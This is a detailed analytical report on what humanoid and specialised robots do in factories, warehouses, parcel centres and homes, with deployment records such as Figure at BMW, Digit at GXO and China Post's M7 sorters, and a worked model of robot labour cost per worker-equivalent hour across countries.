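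Hardware takes longer partly because some faults appear only with use. A rig running at Aero Hand Open's test speed could complete a million cycles in ten days, but without the loads, knocks and dust of real work. At warehouse speed, the same test takes almost four months, and a redesigned part has to repeat all of it. A company also can't send new legs to robots it has already sold. Hands are an exception. Digit 5 has a standard mounting plate for its tools, so an owner could fit a better hand without replacing the robot.

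### What people can do with the same robots

There is a good argument that the body matters less than this evidence suggests. RoboDojo's human operators completed every real-world task, while models controlling the same arms mostly failed. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, apparently steered by people. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough to tend a bar but the software was not. Operators also get little or no touch feedback, so many chores may not need it.

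Cheap grippers can also do a lot under software control. Physical Intelligence's robots did most of Holson's household challenges with two-fingered grippers, but took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all of them. Pei cites a review of 125 papers which found that human-like hands gave no advantage in turning and shifting objects within the grip, but that more complex hands could do a wider range of tasks. Simple grippers may therefore be enough for one job but not for the full range of household jobs.

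An operator's success shows what a robot can do for a few minutes on tasks that testers chose with its arms in mind, but not whether it could still manage its 300,000th grasp. Some engineers do see the body as the main constraint. Matt Culver, a mechanical engineer at the electronics company Seacomp, told Tuddenham that "hardware is the limiting factor" for humanoids in factories.

The hardware a robot needs depends on where it works. Two arms bolted to a bench run on mains power and can't fall over, and a technician can replace a worn gripper in minutes. Buyers who want these arms to pack boxes or sort parts are mostly waiting for better software. A robot that climbs stairs in a house with small children also needs legs that fail safely and durable hands.

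## What robots do at work in factories, warehouses and homes

Many robots already work without human control in warehouses, hospitals and mines, but nearly all do a single job. The humanoids now working in factories and parcel centres also do a single job each, and public accounts of their work rarely include how often people had to help. Parcel sorting allows the fairest comparison between humanoids, people and specialised machines. In August 2026, humanoids at a Chinese postal centre sorted about 800 parcels an hour at a steady pace. A person sorts about 1,500, and the maker of a specialised two-armed machine gives its speed as 2,000.

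### Epoch AI's 14 tasks

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how well robots could do 14 tasks with nobody controlling them. Five were industrial tasks, six were household chores and three were kinds of navigation. For each task, they took the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and judged how reliable it was, how fast it was compared with a person, what it cost, and whether its skill transferred to new places and objects. They then placed the task in one of five categories.

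| Category | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Some of the skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
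| Pilot | Real work in a few places | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production | Commercial use with proven value | Picking items of varied weight and fragility; underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks reached the last two categories, but only one of the 11 others did, because navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

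The exception was picking items in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments, including fragile ones such as bags of sweets. It works at close to a person's speed and calls for help with items it can't handle, but it can barely move and works in an area closed to people. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. The difference between those figures is large enough that it is unclear how much labour the robots save.

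In most handling tasks, robots were three to ten times slower than people. The report argues that speed is not the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but this is true only at the fast end of the range. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does 6.7 hours of a person's work, while one ten times slower does two hours.

Price looked like a smaller obstacle in homes than people might expect. A $20,000 robot that did everything a $175-a-week cleaner does would pay for itself in a little over two years, but no robot had yet cleaned a whole kitchen.

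Rivière and Denain see transfer to new tasks and places as the main obstacle, because most demonstrations use a robot trained for one task in one place. For example, a robot at Berkeley that helps to build an IKEA shelf can position only one type of plank, and a person drives all the screws. Laundry and tidying were the most promising exceptions, since Physical Intelligence's robots had done both with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar homes.

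At least one judgement in the February 2026 assessment is already out of date. Rivière and Denain knew of no workplace where robots did their package-sorting task, but China Post began trials of humanoid sorters in March 2026.

### Humanoids at BMW and GXO

In November 2025, Figure AI's humanoid robot finished 11 months of work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, one of the best-documented factory jobs for a humanoid. It moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). That is about one part every 50 seconds. Figure AI published these totals, and BMW has not disputed them.

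Interesting Engineering identifies the robot as a Figure 03, but Figure AI introduced that model only in October 2025, so its predecessor must have done most of the work. The report also describes daily ten-hour shifts, which over eleven months would come to about 2,400 hours on weekdays alone, about twice the reported total. Either the robot started full shifts late in the trial, which would be normal for a new machine, or it stood idle for about half of its scheduled time. The totals also do not show how often a person stepped in.

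BMW has also tried using Figure AI's robot to move components from containers to trolleys. In August 2026 Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, said the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. BMW has no obvious reason to understate the results of its own trial, so his statement is better evidence about speed than Figure's totals. In the same article, Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center warns that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs.

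Agility's Digit has the longest commercial record of any humanoid. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, it lifts plastic bins called totes off mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. It has moved more than 100,000 totes, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility's stock-market filing shows only three robots at its flagship customer, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

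If the robots had moved all 100,000 totes in a single year of 250 eight-hour shifts, they would have averaged 50 an hour between them, or about 17 each. A person who took 15 seconds per tote would move 240 an hour. The robots' low rate may reflect how many totes the warehouse needed to move rather than how fast Digit can work, but the total is small for a site that has used the robots since 2024.

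Sources disagree about how many other places use Digit. In *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, Crowe (2026) reported that Agility said it had deployed the robot at nine customer sites. The Robot Report refers to "commitments across nine customer facilities", which is a weaker claim, since a company can commit to a robot before it arrives. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker* (2026) estimates that about 75 Digits are in use, with a plausible range of 40 to 150. It found public confirmation of heavy use at only two sites, Flowery Branch and a South Carolina plant owned by the parts maker Schaeffler, where Digit has worked eight-hour shifts since early 2025.

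Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, roughly what six workers would earn in six months at $30 an hour. Its 65,000 hours of operation, spread over 75 robots, average about 870 hours each, or 22 working weeks. The total does not separate useful work from testing and waiting.

GXO, the customer, plans to put Digit to work at two more sites in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). This is a better sign that the robots are useful, because GXO has watched them for about three years and has data that outsiders lack. Two sites is still a cautious step for a large logistics company.

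### Parcel sorting

China Post uses humanoids to feed parcels into automatic sorting machines. The robot picks a parcel out of a mixed pile, turns it so a scanner can read the label, and places it on the machine. It sets aside awkwardly shaped parcels that could jam the sorter. Traditional equipment handles this work badly because parcels vary so much. For example, a soft plastic bag needs a different grip from a cardboard box.

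Most reports are about the M7, made by the Beijing company RobotEra. It has a head, arms and five-fingered hands but no legs, because it spends its whole shift beside a conveyor. Eight were on trial in Guangzhou in August 2026. By November, 45 were at work in Hangzhou, according to the Polish article *45 humanoidalnych robotów dostało pracę na poczcie* (Łysoń, 2026).

Most reports repeat the figure of 1,200 parcels an hour, which Xinhua's *China's AI Robots Sort Up to 1,200 Parcels an Hour* (2026) gives as a maximum. According to 钛媒体's Chinese news item *星动纪元自研具身分拣机器人落地十余个物流中心，分拣峰值达1500件/小时*, RobotEra says its robots reached that speed in the laboratory but sorted only 800 to 900 parcels an hour when they first worked on real lines. The company then recorded how experienced sorters worked and retrained its model. By November the robots had reached a peak of 1,500 parcels an hour.

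*China Post has begun deploying humanoid robots to sort packages* (2026), from the Taiwanese site King of Computer Media, cites a Chinese state newspaper in giving a stable sorting speed of 800 for August. It also gives the usual benchmark for human sorters. The table compares these figures with those of specialised machines from ABB, a large maker of industrial robots, and Dexterity, an American robotics company.

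| Sorter | Parcels per hour | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| M7, laboratory | 1,200 | Maker's figure |
| M7, first work on real lines | 800–900 | Maker's figure |
| M7, Guangzhou, August 2026 | 800 | Stable speed |
| M7, November 2026 | 1,500 | Peak, maker's figure |
| Figure 03, livestreamed test | 1,248 | Average over 200 hours, with very uniform parcels |
| Chinese sorting worker | 1,500 | Industry benchmark; skilled workers reach 1,800 |
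| ABB parcel machine | Up to 1,500 | Peak, maker's figure |
| Dexterity two-armed cell | 2,000 | Sustained, maker's figure |

The M7's peak speed matches the peak listed on ABB's product page, *Robotic Parcel Inductor*. Its sustained speed was 800 picks an hour, while Dexterity gives 2,000 for a cell that also has two arms. According to Dexterity's *Autonomous Package Induction for a Global Parcel Carrier*, the carrier required more than 2,000 picks an hour at peak with few human interventions, so the M7 would not yet qualify for that job.

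Some comparisons with specialized machines are unfair to general-purpose robots. A system from the Chinese company Wayzim handles 10,000 parcels an hour, but its job is to separate a heap of parcels into single pieces. Such equipment does not replace feeding a sorter by hand.

The makers' accuracy figures are harder to interpret. RobotEra claims "operational effectiveness" above 90% in Hangzhou, but Łysoń notes that nobody has explained what this measures or given the output over a full shift. A similar robot, the H007, sorts 1,200 parcels an hour with at least 95% accuracy, according to 龙华网's *热浪中的快递分拣新工友* (2026), a local Chinese news report. That would mean up to 60 errors an hour. ABB gives a picking accuracy of more than 99.5%, which would mean fewer than eight failures an hour at its top speed, although picking up a parcel is only part of sorting it.

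The H007's maker, a Shenzhen company registered only in April 2026, says it has placed more than 200 of the robots in the postal system of Guangdong province. Its robots run a model called ERA-42, which is also the name of RobotEra's model. Because the two sets of results may come from closely related machines, they can't be treated as independent confirmation.

The maker says a new site needs about 15 days of data collection before the robots can start. The robots also fit into existing lines.

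The robots do a small share of the sorting so far. The Guangzhou centre handles 6.5 million items a day. Eight robots, each sorting 800 items an hour for 20 hours a day, would sort 128,000, or about 2%.

In a 200-hour livestreamed test on a similar job, Figure AI's robots sorted 249,558 packages. Three Figure 03 robots took turns, so each averaged about 416 packages an hour, including its time away from the belt. A human intern who competed with them for ten hours won by 192 packages, or about 1.5%. If the robots kept to their combined average speed in that contest, the intern sorted about 1,270 packages an hour, well below the Chinese benchmark.

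The parcels were also unusually easy, as the soft ones differed only in colour and the boxes came in just two sizes. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that Adcock, the chief executive, announced "zero failures" after the first day. That seems to mean only that the work never stopped, since a robot can misplace a parcel without stopping. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* notes that Bloomberg's account of the run gave no failure rates or details of how the robots recovered from jams.

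### Factory trials in China

Chinese factories are also introducing robots one workstation at a time. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes trials by Aitu, a sewing technology company in Zhejiang province, in which robots separate pieces of cut fabric, lift them and line them up for a sewing machine. The cloth is slippery and stretches under too much force, so the task tests how well the robots handle soft materials.

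Aitu says its robots separate the pieces successfully 97% of the time and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets quality standards. At those rates, about 95% of pieces would get through both steps, leaving about one in 20 for a person to deal with. Aitu's figures are for one type of garment in one fabric. The company estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, but that depends on how fast the robot works, which Xinhua does not report. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, expects robots to be confined to single processes until about 2028.

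Unusually precise figures are available for the G2, a wheeled robot from the Shanghai company AGIBOT. Xinhua, which prints the maker's name as "PIABOT", reports that it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. By the 3/*n* rule, an error-free run of that length is still consistent with a true rate of up to three failures a shift. On another line, a G2 tapped holes in seat-belt parts in "as little as 12.9 seconds", where a worker had needed about 18. This compares the robot's best time with a person's usual one.

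The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, as Rivière and Denain report. This is one of the more impressive claims from any factory because the connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag. Even at that reliability, a robot that handled a connector every ten seconds would fail about once every 17 minutes.

### Homes and laundries

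There is less public evidence about robots' work in homes than in factories or warehouses. By July 2026, 1X had taken more than 10,000 pre-orders for Neo, its home humanoid, and opened a factory to build it, but Interesting Engineering could not find independent confirmation of how many customers had received one. Neo has watered plants in a demonstration, but Rivière and Denain say it does not appear to have done so autonomously.

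A remote operator can make a home robot useful before its software is ready, but a person is still doing the chore, and a stranger can see into the house.

Loki Robotics has run wheeled cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. The company says many unusual situations needed a remote operator. One of its robots took about ten times as long as a person to carry a rubbish bag out of a building. At that speed, a robot does 48 minutes of a person's work in an eight-hour shift, before subtracting the operator's time.

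The strongest record for a household chore comes from commercial laundries. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. The failures, about five napkins, were minor because they didn't stop the robot and someone could refold them later. DYNA's robot then folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed quality checks. However, a laundry's towels are nearly identical, unlike a family's washing, which includes inside-out shirts and odd socks.

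### Machines that do one job

Companies bought about 17 transport robots for every full-size humanoid in 2025. They bought almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, 24% more than in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots, which mostly guide visitors or carry a video link, were the next largest group, followed by floor cleaners.

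These figures are less exact than IFR's count of industrial robots. IFR (2025) describes a survey of more than 900 companies, supplemented by desk research, and the sample varies each year. Some of the 24% growth could therefore come from a change in which companies answered.

Amazon has more than a million robots, most with little autonomy. Its Proteus robot carries loads of up to 400 kg around warehouses at about 4 km an hour. Thousands of driverless trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu haul material in remote mines with little human oversight. These machines fit the pattern in Epoch AI's assessment because their work is mostly navigation.

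Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled base with one arm, takes boxes out of trailers and containers and puts them on a conveyor. Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes and now unload about 800,000 a week for customers including DHL, Gap and Maersk, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The 50 million total is about 500 times the number of totes Digit has moved for GXO.

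If a person unloads 400 boxes an hour, the whole Stretch fleet does the work of about 50 full-time people. An employee also has to bring Stretch to the right place, and it can do no other work once the trailer is empty.

### How a pilot can mislead

Companies choose which jobs to try and which results to publish. Figure AI's parcels came in a few shapes, and Aitu quoted its results for a single fabric. These choices are reasonable at the start of a trial, but a buyer can learn little from them about how a robot would handle mixed parcels or work in a factory that changes fabric every week. A maker that runs ten pilots can also publicise only the best one.

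Speed figures usually leave out the people who look after the robots. The labour a robot saves is:

work saved per robot-hour = time a person would need for the same output − time people spend helping the robot

A person working at the Chinese benchmark rate would need 32 minutes to sort the 800 parcels that an M7 sorts in an hour. If the robot fails on 5% of parcels and a person takes 30 seconds to correct each one, the corrections take 20 minutes and the robot saves only 12 minutes of labour. At a 1% failure rate, it would save 28 minutes. Two robots advertised at 800 parcels an hour could therefore differ more than twofold in the labour they save.

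People standing by have the same effect. 龙华网 reports that five H007 robots worked inside a fence at a mail centre in Shenzhen while employees kept watch, but it doesn't say how many employees. If two watched full-time, each robot-hour would take 24 minutes of human labour. Remote operators are even easier to miss, because they don't appear in photographs of the site. IFR says that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation.

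Announcements of future orders add to the confusion because they count robots that aren't yet at work. In November 2026 GXO and the American humanoid maker Apptronik planned to roll out up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Agility has an order for 1,000 robots, but it comes from a related party and the robots ship in 2027. Many humanoids already sold don't do ordinary work. Only about 9% of those that Unitree, the largest maker, sold in 2025 went to industrial uses.

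Interesting Engineering advises buyers to ask how many robots are in the field, the average time between unplanned interventions, and the share of a shift that a robot completes without remote help. Makers seem to feel pressure to provide such figures. In October 2026 AGIBOT proposed its own measure of productive robot work, according to The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026). A measure a maker designs for its own robots is less useful to buyers than one an independent body applies to all makers.

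Early results from a pilot can also understate how well a robot will soon perform. The M7 sorted 500 to 600 parcels an hour when tests began in Hangzhou in April 2026, and up to 1,200 later that year.

These deployments also provide little evidence about general language models, because most began before September 2026 with specialised models or conventional software. A language model might remove the 15 days of data collection at each new parcel centre, but it could not yet do the sorting directly. At ten seconds per decision and one decision per parcel, a robot would sort at most 360 parcels an hour, less than half the M7's steady speed in August.

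## The hourly cost of a robot compared with a worker

At today's prices, a humanoid usually costs more than an American warehouse worker for the same amount of work. A $100,000 robot working at half a person's speed costs about $43 for each hour of a person's work that it replaces. An 80% price cut only lowers this to about $22, because the robot is still slow and someone still has to supervise it. Published estimates run from under $1 an hour to more than $50, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about speed, supervision and working hours. Some also count only part of the cost.

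### A formula and an example

The worker-equivalent hourly cost is:

(capital + upkeep + energy + supervision, per robot-hour) ÷ (speed × completion)

Speed is the robot's output compared with a person's in the same time. Completion is the share of the work the robot finishes without help. Gao and colleagues argue that a cost per success should also include failed attempts, human help and a share of the training costs. Dividing by completion accounts for the failed attempts, and including supervision accounts for the help.

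Capital is the purchase price spread over the robot's life, with interest, as in a loan with equal yearly payments:

capital per hour = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ hours worked per year

Here r is the interest rate and n is the robot's life in years. The table applies this to a $100,000 robot.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Three-year life, 10% interest, 4,000 hours a year | $10.05 |
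| Upkeep | $10,000 a year | $2.50 |
| Energy | 200 watts at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | $0.04 |
| Supervision | One person at $40 an hour for five robots | $8.00 |
| Total | | $20.59 |

If the robot works at half a person's speed and completes 95% of the work, dividing its total hourly cost by 0.475 gives about $43 for each hour of a worker's output. If the robot's price is $20,000 and its upkeep is $2,000 a year, it costs $10.55 an hour, or about $22 for each hour of a worker's output. Supervision then makes up three quarters of the cost.

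### Checking the assumptions

Electricity adds little to the hourly cost. *Models Matter* (2026), a paper on robots that learn tasks involving physical contact, measured the power used by a research arm and its controller at 200 watts, and put the electricity for the arm's whole life at about $800. Even a robot drawing a kilowatt would use only 20 cents of electricity an hour.

The upkeep figure is probably too low. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark of the economics of delivery robots, uses an estimate that maintaining a service robot costs 10–20% of its price each year, and more for a humanoid that needs a specialist technician. Agility charges 18% of Digit's purchase price a year for software and maintenance together.

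A three-year life is a compromise between the five years Agility assumes and the possibility that robots go out of use sooner. Agility wrote down the value of its equipment by $2.8 million in 2025, and most of that equipment was robots it had already deployed. It didn't specify in its filing which equipment lost value. In *Agility Robotics*, an analysis of the company's finances, the venture investor Sankar (2026) suspects that older robots were going out of use early.

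The least certain assumption is how many robots one person can supervise. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), a study of robot training, one operator watched four robots as they collected data. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, says one person can supervise 50 or more if they step in only for unusual situations. Edwards co-founded Plus One Robotics, which sells systems of this kind.

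The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on how often the robots fail. Five robots working at half a person's speed do 2.5 hours of a person's work in an hour. If they fail on 5% of it, the supervisor has about 7.5 minutes of work to finish by hand. Fifty robots failing at the same rate would leave 75 minutes of work every hour, more than one person can do. A ratio of 50 robots to one supervisor therefore needs a completion rate above 96% at half speed, and above 98% at full speed.

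The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the $43 example.

| Change | Worker-equivalent hourly cost |
|---|---|
| One supervisor per robot | $111 |
| One shift (2,000 hours a year) | $70 |
| Two-year life | $53 |
| Upkeep of $20,000 a year | $49 |
| Completion of 99% | $42 |
| 5% interest | $42 |
| Supervisor paid $24 an hour | $37 |
| Five-year life | $36 |
| 8,000 hours a year | $30 |
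| One supervisor for 50 robots | $28 |
| Price of $20,000, upkeep of $2,000 | $22 |
| Full human speed | $22 |

Doubling the robot's speed saves as much as cutting its price by 80%. Changing the interest rate, or the completion rate by a few points, has little direct effect on the hourly cost, but the completion rate also limits how many robots one person can supervise. The amount of supervision affects the hourly cost most. A robot that needs its own full-time operator costs far more than the worker it replaces, unless the operator earns much less than that worker.

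### What humanoids cost to buy

Agility sells Digit to businesses for about ten times the price of a home humanoid. Crowe reports the Digit terms from Agility's filing with American regulators. *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026), a buyers' guide on a small technology site, gives the price of 1X's Neo. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells subscriptions, give the price of the Unitree G1 in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*.

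| Humanoid | Price | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | About $27,300 before tax | Carry 5 kg with bent arms for 10–15 minutes, then cool down for 5–10 |
| 1X Neo | $20,000, or $499 a month | Some household chores, with a remote operator for what it can't do alone |
| Agility Digit 5 | $200,000 plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year, or $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for deployment | Move bins between machines |
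| Tesla Optimus | Target of $20,000–30,000 | Not on sale in March 2026 |

The Optimus target reported in beelinkfarm's *Robot ROI Calculator* is a company's hope for a product it had not started selling. Prices also change quickly. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the G1 cost more than $50,000 up to 18 months earlier and that some buyers now pay well under $20,000.

A low price doesn't guarantee a low hourly cost, because home robots are idle most of the day. If a family uses Neo for two hours a day, the subscription comes to about $8.20 per hour of use. That figure excludes the remote operator's time and doesn't adjust for Neo's speed.

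American buyers also have less access to the cheapest machines. The US communications regulator has put Chinese robots on its import ban list (Black 2026, *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*). Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026.

### The hourly cost of Digit

Agility had to publish its cost assumptions before its shares began trading in November 2026. These assumptions are the best public evidence on the price of humanoid labour, although the company wrote them while trying to attract investors.

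Leasing one Digit costs about $107,000 a year if the deployment fee is spread over five years. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, calculated that this comes to $51 an hour if the robot works 40 hours a week, and $17 an hour if it works two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits, and the robot becomes cheaper than that worker at about 68 hours a week.

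The assumed cost of that worker is probably too high. Sankar starts from the official median wage for American hand labourers and movers, $18.38 an hour, and adds either payroll tax and benefits or an agency's markup to reach $24–28. If the worker costs $26 an hour, the robot has to run about 79 hours a week to break even.

All these figures assume that Digit does as much work in an hour as a person. Rojas notes that Agility has not published how many bins Digit moves in an hour. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary by Minevich (2026) with Navin Chaddha, cites a JPMorgan estimate that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At that speed, Digit's best-case cost doubles to $34 an hour, not including pay for anyone supervising it.

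A robot's speed can matter less when other machines set the pace. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Digit moved 66 bins an hour in a conference demonstration, and argue that this is enough where a person would spend much of the time waiting for other machines. If the conveyor only needs 66 bins an hour, a faster person won't move any more, but the employer could give that person other work during the waits, which is harder with Digit.

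Agility also told investors that a customer would recover the purchase price in about 1.1 years. 虎嗅网's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing, explains that this figure assumes 120 hours of work a week and leaves out the deployment fee and the $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Including both costs lengthens the payback period to about 1.4 years. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, the payback period would be 3.7 years.

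Buying is cheaper than leasing if the robot lasts. A purchase costs about $400,000 over five years, which Minevich converts to $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two. Adding 10% interest raises these figures to about $47 and $24. Under a lease, Agility carries the risk that the robot wears out or becomes obsolete.

### What the parts cost

The parts for a Digit are estimated to cost almost 17 times as much as those for a G1. Sankar, citing Agility's filing, puts the parts for one Digit 5 at about $150,000. Knuhtsen and colleagues examined the G1's design, spoke to the makers of its components, and estimated that its parts cost $8,976. That estimate implies that Unitree's gross profit is about two thirds of the sale price.

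Much of the difference comes from the machines themselves. Digit 5 weighs more than three times as much as the G1 and has to carry heavy bins through long shifts. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Chinese parts cost 20–40% less than Western equivalents, which can explain only a small part of the 17-fold gap. Unitree also makes its own motors and gearboxes, and in much larger numbers. Agility expects its parts cost to fall steeply as production grows.

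An early customer will pay $100,000 a year for each Digit, while the materials in the previous model cost $125,000. Black sees a mismatch between these figures, but the contract runs for three years and brings in about $300,000 per robot, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. But the customer also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares, so it effectively pays less than the stated price.

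Actuators make up the largest share of a humanoid's parts cost. Knuhtsen and colleagues put that share at 50–70%, and the investment bank William Blair puts it at more than half. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consulting firm Roland Berger, gives a lower share, with actuators accounting for $4,000 of the $11,000 parts cost of an advanced humanoid. It puts the parts cost of an entry-level humanoid at $3,900. These figures are projections. The study links the advanced model to a price of $20,000–30,000 in 2035, and according to the study, actuator costs still have to fall by 50–90%.

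Hands account for a large part of a robot's upkeep, though a smaller part of its purchase price. Roland Berger says that advanced hands last less than a year in heavy use, and it estimates that the parts for an advanced humanoid's hands cost about $1,400. If a warehouse robot makes 9,000 grasps a day for 300 days a year and uses both hands for every grasp, it would wear out 5.4 sets of hands rated for 500,000 grasps each year. Even at that low price, replacements would cost about $7,600 a year, or $1.90 an hour over 4,000 hours.

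### Workers in four countries

Labor costs vary much more between countries than robot prices do, so a robot that is well worth its price in Germany may not be worth buying in Bangladesh. German industrial workers cost their employers an average of €43.40 (roughly $50) an hour in 2025, according to Federal Statistical Office figures quoted by Xpert.Digital, a German business blog.

China's statistics bureau put average factory pay in 2023 at about 72,000 yuan in private firms and 104,000 yuan in other firms. With 2,400 working hours a year and typical social insurance contributions, that comes to roughly $5–8 an hour, and pay has risen since. Bangladesh set a minimum wage for garment workers of 12,500 taka a month in late 2023, or about 50 cents an hour.

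Supervisors are also cheaper in low-wage countries, which lowers the hourly cost of a robot there. The table uses the original example, with one supervisor for five robots, but assumes that the supervisor costs one and a half times as much as the local worker.

| | Worker, per hour | $100,000 robot, per worker-equivalent hour | $20,000 robot, per worker-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, warehouse | $26 | $43 | $22 |
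| Germany, industry | $50 | $58 | $37 |
| China, factory | $6.50 | $31 | $9 |
| Bangladesh, garment minimum | $0.50 | $27 | $6 |

The expensive robot costs more than a worker in every country compared. The cheap one costs clearly less than a worker in Germany and slightly less in the United States, where buyers have the most trouble importing it. In China, which makes most of the cheap robots, it still costs about 45% more than a worker, though a somewhat faster robot would close that gap. In Bangladesh, even if the robot itself were free, its upkeep and low speed would make it more expensive than a worker.

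The cost comparison depends as much on the choice of worker as on the choice of country. Live in the Future, a technology site, compares robots with the average American private-sector worker, who costs $48.27 an hour. That average includes engineers, managers and nurses, but a robot that carries bins competes with people who cost about half as much.

### Why published estimates differ so much

Changing the assumptions in the $43 example reproduces nearly the whole range of published estimates. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

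| Change | Worker-equivalent hourly cost |
|---|---|
| $100,000 robot, half speed, one supervisor for five | $43 |
| Price falls to $20,000 and upkeep to $2,000 a year | $22 |
| One supervisor for 50 robots, 99% completion | $6.80 |
| Full human speed | $3.40 |
| Five-year life, 7,000 hours a year | $1.90 |
| Leave out the purchase price | $1.10 |
| Leave out the supervisor | $0.30 |

Roland Berger's figure of $2 an hour is near the low end of the estimates. Its press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), describes this as running costs "in the future". Minevich says the figure covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance but not the robot. Rojas also includes depreciation, which is the purchase price spread over time. Depreciation adds about a dollar an hour or less for a $25,000 robot, but for a robot at Digit's price it adds more than $6 an hour, even if the robot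 works 31,000 hours in its life.

Other low estimates are also forecasts. William Blair expects costs below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* reports that IDTechEx, a market research firm, expects less than $5 by about 2030, but only for robots in nearly constant use. IDTechEx also warns that an hour of robot work is not directly comparable to an hour of human work. RethinkX, a think tank that says more than a billion humanoids could be in use within two decades, projects a cost below $1 an hour before 2035.

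Two articles in Live in the Future show how much a robot's hourly cost can depend on assumptions, even when the purchase price is similar. One gives $17.18 an hour for a $95,000 robot working two shifts, and the other gives $5.11 for a $100,000 robot. To reach $5.11, the second robot would have to work almost 20,000 hours even if upkeep, power and supervision were free. The first article says a third shift would cut the cost to $7.71. But working 50% more hours can lower the hourly cost by at most a third, to $11.45, so something besides the number of shifts must have changed.

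Banks disagree most about speed. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that one humanoid costing $5 an hour could do the work of two people, according to OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*. JPMorgan says that it takes two humanoids to replace one person. At $5 per robot-hour, replacing an hour of human work would cost $2.50 at Morgan Stanley's speed and $10 at JPMorgan's. Morgan Stanley's estimate was for what robots might do, while JPMorgan's was for today's machines. Speeds measured in parcel centres and factories are much closer to JPMorgan's figure.

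Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the G1 costs less than $30 an hour today with a person steering it all the time. They assume a two-year life, two shifts, a yearly service contract at 15% of the price and no resale value. At a price of $27,300, the robot costs about $17,700 a year. Since it spends a third to half of its time cooling down, the hardware costs roughly $7–9 for each hour it works, which leaves about $21–23 of the $30 for the operator. Using the robot therefore saves money only if the operator costs less than the worker would have, or steers another robot while the first one cools. A company could hire operators in a country with lower wages, but that would move the job abroad without automating it.

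### Paying for large models

General language models add a cost that none of these estimates include. In the Robocurve tests by Leet and colleagues, running a model cost from $5 to $245 an hour. The time the robot spends waiting for the model is also expensive. At $20.59 per robot-hour, the cost of one subtask, such as putting an object in a safe, is as follows.

| Model and setting | Model cost | Robot cost | Total per subtask |
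|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | $1.22 | $0.58 | $1.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | $0.38 | $1.43 | $1.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | $1.67 | $0.65 | $2.32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort, priority service | $0.97 | $2.90 | $3.87 |
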